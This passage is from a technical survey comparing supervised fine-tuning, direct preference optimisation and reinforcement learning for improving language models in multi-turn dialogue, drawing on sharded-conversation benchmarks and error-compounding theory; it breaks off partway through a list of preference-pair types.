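# Fine-tuning language models for multi-turn dialogue: supervised, preference-based and reinforcement-learning approaches compared

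## What goes wrong when a task is spread over several messages

In multi-turn dialogue, a user and a language model exchange several messages about the same matter. People commonly use chatbots this way, asking for something, reading the reply, then adding a detail they forgot or correcting one they got wrong. But developers have tested their models mainly on single messages that state a whole task, and a model that does well on those often does much worse when the same information is spread over several messages.

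Several kinds of training aim to improve how models handle tasks spread over several messages. Supervised fine-tuning has the model imitate example conversations. Direct preference optimisation trains it on pairs of replies, one marked better than the other. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers disagree about how fully these methods fix the problem. In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that none of the three addresses the underlying cause, which they take to be the model's tendency to stick to its earlier reasoning even after the user has corrected it.

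### How a model takes part in a conversation

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token based on the text so far, and a program picks one and adds it to the text. In a dialogue, that text includes the history, which is all the earlier turns. Each turn consists of a user message and the model's reply. A mistake in the second turn is therefore part of the input in the third, alongside the facts that the user supplied.

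In an invented example, Mia bakes 6 trays of 8 rolls, gives away 12 and sells the rest at $2 each, and a user wants to know how much she earns. In one message this is easy: 48 rolls less 12 leaves 36, and 36 × $2 = $72. Now suppose the user spreads the task over four messages. He first asks how much Mia earns from her rolls, then writes that she bakes 6 trays of 8, and then that a roll costs $2. The model could ask how many rolls she sells, but instead it assumes she sells all 48 and answers $96. In the fourth message, the user adds that Mia gives away 12 rolls and sells only the rest. The model now has every fact it needs, but its earlier answer and working are still in the conversation history, and it replies that free rolls bring in no money, so the total stays at $96.

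Developers build such a model in two stages. In pretraining the model learns to predict the next token on a very large body of text. Post-training then adjusts it so that it behaves as a useful assistant, and fine-tuning is the general word for further training of this sort. Researchers in the field usually describe the model as a policy: a rule that gives each possible reply a probability, given the history. If h is the history and y is a reply made of the tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, the policy π gives

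π(y | h) = π(y₁ | h) × π(y₂ | h, y₁) × π(y₃ | h, y₁, y₂) × …

Training changes these probabilities. Reinforcement learning does this with a reward, a number that scores a reply or a whole conversation. For Mia's rolls, the reward could be 1 if the final answer is $72 and 0 otherwise. A program that checks this is called a verifier.

Training is on-policy when it uses text written by the current model, and off-policy when the text comes from another source, such as a human writer, a stronger model or an earlier version of the same model. The distinction matters more for conversations than for single answers, because a model trained off-policy on transcripts without errors like the $96 gets no practice in recovering from its own.

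### The sharded-conversation experiment

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) provides the standard measurement of the problem. Most earlier tests strung together subtasks that an examiner could grade one by one. Laban and colleagues wanted to keep the task fixed and vary only how quickly the user discloses it.

The researchers started from existing benchmark tasks and split each one into pieces called shards. One example is a school problem in which Jay needs 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour, while 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the remaining facts in four more messages. The first piece always states the overall aim, each later piece adds one element, and together they contain the same information as the original. A language model proposed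 the splits, and the researchers reviewed and edited every one by hand.

They then compared three ways of presenting a task. The full prompt gives the original wording in one message. The concatenated prompt lists the pieces as bullet points, also in one message. In the sharded conversation, the user reveals at most one piece per turn. The concatenated prompt serves as a control, because if splitting and rewording the task had lost information, scores would fall even when all the pieces were given at once.

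The small model GPT-4o-mini simulated the user. It held all the pieces of the task, chose the one that best fitted the exchange so far and reworded it lightly. If the tested model asked a sensible question, the simulated user could answer with the relevant piece. Nobody told the tested model that the task would arrive in parts. Whenever the tested model offered a solution, the system extracted and scored it, and the conversation ended when a solution was right or the pieces ran out. In the ICLR version of *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) point out that this scoring favours the sharded setting, since the model gets several attempts and keeps its best score. They also checked several hundred conversations by hand and found that simulation errors had put the tested model at a disadvantage in fewer than 2% of them.

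The six tasks were writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving school mathematics problems, captioning tables and summarising about twenty documents with citations. The first four are simply right or wrong, while the last two receive a score between 0 and 100. With 90 to 120 instructions per task, 15 models and ten runs of each combination, the experiment came to more than 200,000 conversations. GPT-4.1's results are close to the average for the group:

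| Task | Full prompt | Concatenated prompt | Sharded conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Tool calls | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

The multi-turn gap is the loss in score from splitting a task over several messages. The multi-turn ratio is the sharded score divided by a single-turn score. With the full-prompt score as the divisor, the ratio averaged 61% over the 15 models, which is equivalent to the 39% drop that other papers usually quote. This drop is relative, so a model that falls from 90 to 55 has lost 35 points, or 39% of its original score. The paper's introduction also describes a fall from 90% to 65%, which would be a relative drop of 28%, but the results for individual models support the larger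 figure. The concatenated prompt kept 95.1% of the full-prompt score, so rewording explains little of the loss.

The problem also affected strong models. The ratios ranged from 50.5% for OLMo-2-13B to 66.1% for Llama 4 Scout, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 64.5%. Reasoning at length before answering did not help o3 and DeepSeek-R1, whose ratios were 64.1% and 60.8%. Their replies were on average a third longer than those of the other models, which left more room for unfounded assumptions.

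### Lost ability or lost reliability

A model's average score can fall because it can no longer do a task at all or because it now succeeds only some of the time. Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times to separate the two. They define aptitude as the 90th percentile of the ten scores, roughly what the model achieves on a good run, and unreliability as the 90th percentile minus the 10th, the gap between a good run and a bad one.

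Averaged over the models, aptitude fell by about 16% from the full prompt to the sharded conversation, while unreliability rose by 112%. GPT-4.1's scores, for example, fell from 82 to 71 points in its good runs and from 68 to 24 in its bad runs.

A small loss of aptitude can still mean many wrong answers. When answers are marked either right or wrong, a model that solves a problem in five runs out of ten still gets the top aptitude score for that problem, and the five failures all count as unreliability. The split between aptitude and unreliability does show that the model can usually still find the right answer in a sharded conversation. Training can therefore make an existing behaviour more frequent without having to teach a new skill.

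Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks less probable tokens, does not solve the problem. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable token. Lowering it made the models more consistent in single-message tests, but in sharded conversations unreliability stayed around 30 points, because tiny differences in an early reply grow over the following turns.

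Splitting a task over just two messages can make a model much less consistent, so the problem isn't limited to tasks split over five or more, which may be unnatural. Laban and colleagues split 31 instructions into one to eight pieces. For GPT-4o, the gap between good and bad runs grew from 19 points with one piece to 49 with two, and splitting the instructions further made much less difference. These instructions were more complex than most, so a single split might affect simpler requests less.

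To remind the model of earlier instructions, the user restated the entire task in a last message in one variant and repeated all earlier messages in every new one in another. Both variants worked better than the ordinary sharded conversation but not as well as giving the task in a single message, even though the model had the complete task by the end. In the transcripts, the model offered solutions too early, relied heavily on them afterwards, neglected the middle turns and wrote long-winded replies, all of which are likely causes. As Li, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, these patterns do not isolate the harm done by a model's own earlier replies, and isolating it required experiments that edit the conversation history.

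The experiment uses a simulated user who never changes their mind, never gives up and always eventually supplies everything the task needs. Laban and colleagues infer that real conversations go worse. That is plausible, but real users can also notice a bad answer and object to it, which this simulated user does not do. The tasks are all in English and have answers that a program or a fixed scoring scheme can grade, so the results do not cover creative writing, for example.

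### Where the gap stands in 2026

The models in that experiment date from 2025 or earlier. Laban's team has since tested models from GPT-5 onward on the same six tasks, and The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported in February 2026 that the drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10% to 20%. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the article compares sharded conversations with the concatenated prompt, whereas the original 39% compares them with the full prompt. Against the concatenated prompt, the earlier models' drop is roughly 36%.

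The choice of divisor can reverse a result. In a test of speech models, *SCB* (2026) found that GPT-4o Realtime answered 70.0% of questions correctly from the full prompt, 81.6% from the concatenated prompt and 76.6% in sharded conversation. Its multi-turn ratio is 109% when divided by the full-prompt score and 94% when divided by the concatenated-prompt score.

Two studies from September 2026 cover more recent models. Li, Li and colleagues reran all six tasks and found that every model still scored lower when the task was spread over several messages than when it received the full prompt. The drop was 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2, 22.4 for the small open model Qwen3-14B and 19.3 for the older GPT-4o. GPT-4o's drop in the original experiment was about 28 points, so part of the apparent progress since 2025 comes from differences in method. It is fairer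 to compare models within the new study, where GPT-5.6 Luna lost about six points less than GPT-4o. Grok 4.5 had the best full-prompt score of the five models but not the smallest drop.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) report worse results in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*. Across eight models and four of the six tasks, mean accuracy fell from 91.73% with the full prompt to 55.43% in sharded conversation, a ratio of 60%. They scored only the last reply, whereas the original experiment credited the best one. The drop also varied by task. On code, GPT-5.6 Luna went from 96% to 93% and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 98% to 95%, so the gap has nearly closed for these models. On database queries, however, GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 94% to 43% and Claude Sonnet 5 from 94% to 42%.

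Those database figures should be read with some caution, because five of the eight models, of very different sizes, finished between 42% and 43%. This suggests that some feature of the test holds them all back, perhaps the way the simulated user words the pieces or what the scoring program accepts as a final answer. The study has no concatenated prompt that could settle the matter. GPT-5.6 Luna, the only model in both September studies, lost 13.7 points in the first and about 30 in the second. The choice of tasks explains only part of that difference. Even if the model had lost nothing on the two tasks that the second study left out, its average loss on the other four in the first study would be only about 21 points.

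The gap therefore persists in models newer than those in which it was first found. On code it has become small for some models, and on other tasks its size depends heavily on the test. Neither September study covers models released since.

### Different kinds of multi-turn conversation

Training studies do not all measure the same situation, and a method can help in one and do nothing in another. In a sharded conversation, the user adds information bit by bit, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues call MT-Add. The task stays the same throughout, and each message adds true information about it. A model can avoid problems here by waiting to answer until it has enough information.

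In their second setting, MT-Refine, the user states the whole task at the start but gets some of the facts wrong, then corrects them one at a time. In Mia's case, the user might first write that there were 5 trays, for which the right answer is $56, and then explain that there were 6. The model can't avoid this problem by waiting for more information, because the first message looks complete and deserves an answer. It has to rework its own solution from the first step that the correction affects to reach $72.

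Real conversations mix these situations. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) built seven-turn conversations in which the user twice reveals details, twice revises others and twice switches to a related task. GPT 5.5 fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on school mathematics and from 80% to 71% on database queries. It fell less on software repair, from 86% to 80%, though that is a difference of three problems out of 50. GPT 5.1 fell from 72% to zero on the same problems, largely because it used up its allowed tool calls, which is a different fault from misreading the user.

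Proposing a change can lower accuracy even if the user then withdraws it. Chen, Chen and colleagues had the simulated user propose a new value for some fact and then withdraw the proposal, as if Mia's user wondered about 4 trays and decided to stay with 6. Accuracy was 8.06 points lower than in an ordinary sharded conversation. It was 5.55 points lower when the user accepted the change, and 4.43 points lower when the user only asked two clarifying questions about the fact.

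Related follow-up questions are an older and usually gentler test. After the $72 answer, the user might ask what Mia would earn at $3 a roll. The model needs the 36 rolls from before, but the question is complete and has its own answer, $108. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) surveys many such benchmarks, including MT-Bench, which has 80 two-turn dialogues, and MT-Eval, which covers follow-up questions and the recall of earlier facts, among other categories. It is hard to calculate a multi-turn gap from these scores, because the later questions differ from the earlier ones and may be harder to answer or grade. *ToolTurns* (2026), for instance, found that Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 74.7% of opening requests and 68.6% of second follow-ups, but warns that the decline does not isolate the effect of depending on the dialogue. MultiChallenge, which Gupta and Siegel (2026) describe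 in *MultiChallenge Update*, tests further skills, such as retaining an early instruction and reliably editing successive versions of a text.

Long conversations can also fail in two other ways, which are separate problems with their own tests. One is persona drift, in which a model playing a character gradually stops acting like that character. Li, Shen and colleagues treat role-play as a separate category from following instructions. The other is yielding to pressure, which the University of Arizona's *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* examines in seven models. If Mia's user insists without any reason that the answer is $90, the model should keep its answer of $72. A genuine correction requires nearly the opposite response, so a model that has learned to drop its earlier answers too readily could improve on MT-Refine while becoming more likely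 to abandon correct answers under pressure.

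## Supervised fine-tuning on example conversations

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to write the assistant's side of existing conversations. It is usually the first stage of post-training, followed by preference training or reinforcement learning.

### How a conversation becomes a training example

A program first joins the messages into one long string. It follows a chat template, which puts a marker in front of each message to show whether the user or the assistant wrote it. Training penalises low probabilities for the assistant's tokens and ignores the model's predictions of the user's tokens, a step known as masking. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of open training datasets, gives the penalty, or loss, in a form equivalent to

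L = −Σⱼ mⱼ × log π(xⱼ | x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁)

Here xⱼ is the token at position j, and mⱼ is 1 if the assistant wrote that token and 0 otherwise. The loss is zero only when the model gives every assistant token a probability of 1. After each batch of conversations, an optimiser adjusts the model's weights slightly to lower the loss.

In an example conversation about Mia's rolls, the assistant asks how many rolls she sells instead of guessing $96, then answers $72 once it has all the facts. Suppose the last reply has three tokens (a dollar sign, the number 72 and an end marker) and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.95. With natural logarithms, the reply's loss is 0.11 + 1.61 + 0.05 = 1.77, nearly all of it from the number. If training raises the number's probability to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.38. The user's messages about trays and prices add nothing to the loss, but they are still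 part of the model's input and affect the probability it gives to 72.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives two reasons for masking the user's words: predicting them wastes training signal, and the model may memorise prompts instead of learning to answer them.

During training, the model always continues the example's text, even where it would have written something different. It might have answered $96 in the second turn, but its input for the third turn contains the example's sensible question, as though the model had written it.

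### Training on every reply or only the last

Each token's probability depends only on the text before it, so a single pass over a conversation gives the loss for every assistant reply in it. This takes little compute and uses every reply in a good example for training. *Stranger, Fan, or Peer?* (2026), a study of dialogue between characters, instead counts only the last reply in the loss and treats everything before it as context.

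Whether to train on every reply or only the last one matters most when the example conversation contains a mistake. If the assistant first answers $96 and later corrects itself to $72, training on every reply makes both answers more likely. Training on only the last reply keeps the mistake in the history but teaches the model only the correction.

*One-Pass to Reason* (2025) explains that chat systems usually delete a reasoning model's reasoning before the next turn, so the model later sees its earlier answers without it. An ordinary single training pass over the whole conversation would leave the reasoning in, and the model would train on histories unlike those it receives in use. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions of one model. The version that answers directly trains on every assistant reply. The reasoning version trains only on the last reply and its reasoning, but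 each conversation provides up to five training examples by treating successive replies as the last one.

Reply length also affects how much each reply counts in the loss. If a conversation has one reply of 300 tokens and another of 20, averaging the loss over all tokens gives the long reply 94% of the weight. *Megrez2 Technical Report* (2025) describes averaging within each turn first, which would give the two replies equal weight, and reports that this significantly improved accuracy in complex multi-turn conversations.

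### Where the first conversations came from

The Vicuna Team (2023) fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT. Training the 13-billion-parameter version cost around $300. The team computed the loss only on the chatbot's output. They split long conversations into segments that fit the model's 2,048-token limit, so a later segment could lack the start of its conversation.

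Shared logs contain messages from real users, who ask follow-up questions and refer back to earlier messages, but the supply is limited and many of the conversations are short. GPT-4 gave Vicuna, which was fine-tuned on such logs, 92% of ChatGPT's total score on 80 questions, in what Vicuna's developers called a "fun and non-scientific evaluation". Each question stood alone, so the score doesn't measure how well Vicuna handles later turns.

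Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*, replaced the human user with a second copy of ChatGPT. Their dataset, UltraChat, has about 1.5 million dialogues, which start from generated questions, writing requests and passages of existing text. The copy playing the user tended to slip into the assistant's role when it was given only the conversation so far, so the researchers prompted it with various user personalities. They also removed excessive thanks and politeness afterwards. A LLaMA model trained on UltraChat scored 9.02 out of 10 with ChatGPT as judge, a negligible difference from Vicuna's 8.96.

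In *Parrot*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued that ChatGPT is unrealistic when prompted to play the user, because it tends to write complete, self-contained questions, whereas people write "what about a play?" and expect the chatbot to work out the rest. They therefore trained a separate model, Parrot-Ask, to write the user's questions. They trained it on 70,000 ShareGPT conversations with the usual masking reversed, so the loss counted only the user's tokens. Parrot-Ask then continued conversations with ChatGPT from 40,000 opening questions, half from ShareGPT and half from UltraChat.

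The resulting dialogues average 8.7 turns, against 3.9 in UltraChat and 6.7 in ShareGPT. By GPT-4's count, each contains 3.4 questions that depend on earlier context, compared with 1.5 in UltraChat. However, the dialogues are also more than twice as long as UltraChat's, and the share of questions that depend on context is almost the same, at 39% in Parrot and 38% in UltraChat. In ShareGPT it is 69%, so by this measure Parrot-Ask is still far from matching real users.

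Sun and colleagues tested the data by fine-tuning models on different datasets and having GPT-4 score the models' replies from 1 to 10. They used two benchmarks, MT-Bench and their own MT-Bench++, for which annotators extended the MT-Bench dialogues to eight turns.

| Training data | MT-Bench | MT-Bench++ |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 UltraChat dialogues | 6.09 | 6.17 |
| Parrot dialogues with UltraChat openings | 6.33 | 6.36 |
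| 20,000 ShareGPT dialogues | 6.47 | 6.18 |
| Parrot dialogues with ShareGPT openings | 6.70 | 6.26 |
| All 40,000 Parrot dialogues | 6.81 | 6.56 |

The gains range from 0.08 to 0.24 points, though the paper's text reports them as ten times larger, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point. The Parrot dialogues are also longer, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of question style from that of the number of turns. Longer dialogues do seem to help. When the researchers cut the 40,000 dialogues down to their first turn, the MT-Bench++ score fell from 6.56 to 5.90, though this also removed most of the replies the model could learn from. All these results are from before Parrot's additional stage of preference training.

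Training on Parrot's questions teaches a model to refer back to what the user has already said. Early in a sharded conversation, the model instead needs to notice that the user has not yet supplied a necessary fact. None of these three projects measured this ability.

### Newer datasets and selection methods

Later work has concentrated on the quality of the dialogues. In *ConsistentChat*, Chen, Guan and colleagues (2025) sorted ShareGPT conversations by how well they kept to their topic, then trained the same base model on about 10,000 conversations from each group. On MT-Eval, the model trained on consistent conversations had a multi-turn score of 8.03, and the one trained on inconsistent conversations had 6.86. The single-turn scores differed even more, at 8.04 and 6.60, so the consistent conversations were probably better training data in general.

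The team then generated about 15,000 new conversations. For each one, Qwen-2.5-72B first wrote all the user's questions, following one of nine patterns such as solving a problem or teaching a subject. A model was then given all the questions and wrote all the replies in one go. Of the five datasets the researchers compared, this one produced the best multi-turn scores on MT-Eval for all three base models. With Qwen-2.5-7B, for example, it reached 8.38, against 7.86 for ShareGPT and 6.65 for UltraChat. The judge was the same Qwen model that had written the questions, which may have biased the scores towards its own style. On a separate test of consistency, where a Llama model also acted as judge, the fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B averaged 7.32, below the 7.63 scored by the developer's own chat version.

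The drawback of writing the dialogues this way is that the user's messages exist before any reply does, so no user in the dataset ever reacts to a mistake. The model writing the replies also has access to what the user will reveal later. It may therefore write an early answer that already accounts for the 12 rolls Mia gives away, before the user has mentioned them. A model trained to imitate that answer without having this fact learns to guess.

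Fine-tuning can also make a model worse. In *ReSURE*, Du, Xiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on six dialogue datasets in turn. The model's developer had already trained it as an assistant, and it scored 7.13 on MT-Bench before the additional fine-tuning.

| Dataset | After ordinary fine-tuning | After ReSURE |
|---|---|---|
| M2Lingual | 7.21 | 7.16 |
| ChatAlpaca | 6.97 | 7.29 |
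| UltraChat | 6.68 | 7.32 |
| ShareGPT | 6.08 | 7.83 |
| WildChat | 7.14 | 7.21 |
| OpenAssistant | 6.20 | 7.26 |

ReSURE gives less weight to unreliable examples. It keeps a separate running average of the loss for examples with each number of turns, because later turns are usually harder. The threshold is one standard deviation above that average, and the further an example's loss exceeds it, the less the example counts. With a threshold of 2, an example with a loss of 3 gets a weight of about 0.61.

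This weighting probably doesn't explain most of the improvement. On ChatAlpaca, ReSURE beat ordinary fine-tuning by 0.32 points on MT-Bench and by 0.77 on an extended version of the test. When Du and colleagues switched off the weighting and changed nothing else, the scores fell by only 0.10 and 0.06. Some other difference in the training set-up must account for the rest. The method also gives surprising examples less weight. If a model habitually answers too early, an example in which the assistant asks for a missing fact could have a high loss and so count for less.

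Li, Zhang and Ye (2026), in *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning*, select whole conversations before training. Their method groups dialogues by the content of the user's questions and avoids near-duplicates within each group. It then drops dialogues whose replies have the wrong form for the question, such as general advice where the user wanted steps. Finally, it favours dialogues whose replies stick to the user's subject and add something new. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 10,000 selected dialogues and had GPT-4o judge the results. The model scored 8.16 on MT-Eval, against 7.96 with randomly chosen dialogues and 7.81 with no fine-tuning. On TopDial, where the assistant has to steer a conversation towards a target topic, the model scored 7.32 with the selected dialogues and 7.15 with random ones, both lower than its 7.71 without fine-tuning.

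These results are consistent if we account for each model's earlier training. A model that has only been pretrained can barely hold a conversation, and almost any decent set of dialogues improves it greatly. A model that its developer has already trained as an assistant can gain much less from public dialogue data and may lose some of its existing ability. The survey by Li, Shen and colleagues reports a similar conclusion from MT-Bench-101, a test of 21 models in which neither supervised fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning from human feedback reliably improved multi-turn performance.

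### Why errors can compound

The more basic objection to supervised fine-tuning is that it is off-policy. The model learns from conversation histories that others wrote, but in use it has to respond to histories containing its own earlier replies. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias in text generation and distribution shift in imitation learning more generally.

The best-known result on the subject comes from robotics. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, considered programs that copy an expert, for instance to steer a car in a racing game. Suppose the learner departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in the situations that the expert gets into. If J is the total cost over T steps, a theorem that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier states that

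J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

The number of mistakes can grow with T² because the first mistake can happen at any of T steps and can spoil up to T steps. If each step is one reply and the error rate is 1%, a conversation of ten replies could contain one extra bad reply on average (10² × 0.01), compared with 0.1 if mistakes had no effect on one another.

The theorem assumes a loss between 0 and 1 at each step, and ε is measured only in situations the expert encounters. Its upper bound describes the worst case, in which the learner never recovers from a mistake. Some artificial problems come close to this bound, but a conversation may stay far below it, especially if the user points out the mistake.

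Ross and colleagues also show that the extra cost grows only linearly if the learner has a low error rate in the situations it gets into itself and the expert can repair a mistake within a few steps. The extra cost is then at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong choice can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. In DAgger, their method for achieving this, the learner acts, and the expert says what it would have done in each situation that came up. Those answers are added to the training data, and the process repeats. In Mia's case, the model would give its own $96 answer, and an expert would write the reply that should follow once the user mentions the 12 free rolls.

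Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, carry the analysis over to dialogue. They were studying reinforcement learning on fixed histories, but the proof simply compares two policies and so covers supervised fine-tuning as well. For a conversation of H turns, the difference in total reward between the trained policy and the one that wrote the data is at most

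R × [H × ε₀ + (H − 1) × ε₁ + … + 1 × εH₋₁]

where R is the largest reward possible in one turn and each ε measures how far the two policies differ at that turn. In a conversation of four turns, a difference in the first reply counts four times as much as one in the last. Wang and colleagues conclude that errors do compound quadratically. The theorem doesn't establish that, since an upper limit shows only how bad things could get.

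Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that imitation need not scale so badly. Ross and colleagues take the error rate as given, whereas Foster and colleagues analyse how low it becomes when a learner trains on complete examples with the logarithmic loss, as language models do. They prove that the shortfall from the expert grows at most linearly with the number of steps, even if the learner never practises on its own mistakes. The result requires an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, and a learner that uses the same policy at every step and can represent the expert exactly.

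Chat data breaks at least one of these conditions. People and chatbots vary their replies, and Foster and colleagues show that with such experts, quadratic growth can be unavoidable unless mistakes are easy to recover from. A small model may also be unable to represent the stronger model that wrote its examples. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi et al., 2025) proves that for such models, any next-token training objective must, in the worst case, amplify the unavoidable error at least in proportion to sequence length. The theory therefore leaves open how much errors compound in an actual conversation, which only experiments can settle.

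### Can better data reduce the mismatch?

One reply to the objection is that the examples are at fault and better ones would solve the problem, but the evidence on cleaner examples is discouraging. In most of the comparisons above, careful selection improved scores over random selection by a few tenths of a point at most, and none of those studies tested sharded conversations. Cleaning also removes the flawed histories that a model needs to practice on. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that ordinary fine-tuning treats every example as expert work, which implies that all the preceding steps are correct, so the model never learns to recover from failure. Removing the remaining errors from the data would make this worse.

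Training on histories that the model has written itself is more promising. Most of the evidence comes from agents, which are models that work through a task by calling tools over many steps. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) found that, as a task goes on, agents trained by imitation drift further from the situations in the expert's examples, as theory would suggest. It proposes letting the student model begin a task and having an expert model take over partway and finish it. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) mixes steps by student and teacher in the same attempt. On software tasks, this beat ordinary supervised fine-tuning for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. It also beat GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, and on-policy distillation, in which the student writes everything and a teacher model's probabilities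 serve as the target for each token.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE-OPD*, warn that a teacher model may give poor guidance when it reads a history full of the student's errors, so their method gives less weight to tokens on which the teacher is unsure. In conversation, a stronger model that reads the $96 answer might likewise stick to it, which would make its reply a bad example. A verifier can catch this when the task has a checkable answer.

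These results may not fully carry over to dialogue, because a software agent can run a test and see that its program fails, whereas a chatbot often gets no sign of a mistake until the user objects. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that models can teach themselves to close 75% to 100% of the performance gap between sharded conversations and the concatenated prompt.

Using the model's own histories also makes supervised fine-tuning much less attractive, because a developer can no longer download a set of dialogues and train on it once. The developer has to run conversations with the current model, usually against a simulated user, and obtain a good reply to each flawed history. Training then changes the mistakes the model makes, so the developer must collect new conversations and start again.

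## Direct preference optimisation at a single turn

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of good replies but doesn't directly lower the probability of a particular bad one, such as guessing too early that Mia earns $96. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does both by training on preference pairs, each made of a better and a worse reply to the same conversation history. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that older method, developers train a separate reward model on human comparisons, then train the language model to score well on it.

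### From a reward to a loss

DPO starts from the same goal as the older method. The policy π should write replies with a high reward r but stay close to a reference model, π_ref, which is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. For a history h, the quantity to maximise is the average of

r(h, y) − β × log [π(y | h) / π_ref(y | h)]

over the replies y that the policy writes. The average of the logarithm, known as the KL divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. A larger β makes moving away more costly.

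The policy that maximises this average has a known form:

π*(y | h) = π_ref(y | h) × exp(r(h, y) / β) / Z(h)

The optimal policy π* multiplies each reply's reference probability by a factor that grows with the reply's reward. It then divides by the normalising term Z(h), the sum of these products over all possible replies, so that the probabilities add up to 1. This policy is best because the average equals β × log Z(h) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*.

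Suppose Mia's user has mentioned the trays and the price but not the 12 free rolls. The reference model asks how many rolls she sells with probability 0.1 and answers $96 with probability 0.9. Asking has a reward of 1 and answering has a reward of 0. With β = 1, the best policy asks 23% of the time. With β = 0.1, it almost always asks.

For a real model, Z(h) is too expensive to compute, because there are far too many possible replies. Rafailov and colleagues avoid it by solving the formula for the reward:

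r(h, y) = β × log [π*(y | h) / π_ref(y | h)] + β × log Z(h)

Direct preference optimisation uses the Bradley-Terry model of how people compare replies, in which a person prefers reply y⁺ to reply y⁻ with probability σ(r(h, y⁺) − r(h, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). This probability is 0.5 when the rewards are equal and approaches 1 as the first reward increases relative to the second. Both replies answer the same history h, so their rewards contain the same term, β × log Z(h), which cancels because the probability depends only on the difference between the rewards. The terms would not cancel for two conversations with different histories, so comparing whole conversations needs a different derivation.

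Replacing π* with the policy in training gives the loss for one pair:

L = −log σ(β × [log (π(y⁺ | h) / π_ref(y⁺ | h)) − log (π(y⁻ | h) / π_ref(y⁻ | h))])

At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both inner logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of the chosen reply by 2 nats (units of the natural logarithm), which makes it about seven times as likely. Suppose it also lowers the log-probability of the rejected reply by 3 nats, which makes it about a twentieth as likely. The two changes differ by 5 nats, so with β = 0.1 the loss falls to −log σ(0.5) = 0.474.

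Pairs that the model already ranks correctly have less influence. The size of each update is proportional to a weight, σ(−scaled difference), which falls from 0.5 to 0.38 in this example. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. With it, DPO matched or beat a standard reinforcement-learning method at summarisation and single-turn dialogue, in models of up to 6 billion parameters.

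### Building pairs for one turn

The derivation does not limit the length of the history, so any conversation can serve as the history as long as both replies answer its last message. In the example of Mia's rolls, one pair could use the history before the user mentions the free rolls, with a chosen reply that asks how many rolls she sells and a rejected reply that answers $96. Another pair could use the history after the user mentions them, with a chosen reply of $72 and a rejected reply that repeats $96. The second pair's input includes the model's earlier mistake, but the loss covers only the two final replies.

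*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, describes multi-turn preference pairs that differ only in the last turn. If they differed in several turns, one conversation might have the better second reply and the other the better third, and it would be unclear which to prefer. A common shortcut for making pairs is to have a large model write the chosen reply and a small one the rejected reply. Olmo's developers also limited the difference in length between the two replies to 100 tokens, because both model judges and this kind of shortcut tend to favour longer replies.

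What the model learns from a preference pair depends on how the two replies differ. In an example from *Beyond Task-Oriented and Chitchat Dialogues* (2025), both replies correctly tell the user that a hotel has free Wi-Fi, but the chosen one also offers to book a room. Training on such a pair encourages the model to be forthcoming but does little to improve its use of the dialogue history.

Sun, Liu and colleagues designed pairs specifically about the history for Parrot's preference stage. From their dialogues, they selected 10,000 questions that depend on earlier messages, using GPT-4 and a check for pronouns. ChatGPT then wrote flawed replies of three kinds, which gave 30,000 pairs:

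- **Neglect:** ChatGPT answered without seeing the history.
- **Hallucination:** ChatGPT guessed what a pronoun or missing phrase referred to, again without the history, and answered accordingly.
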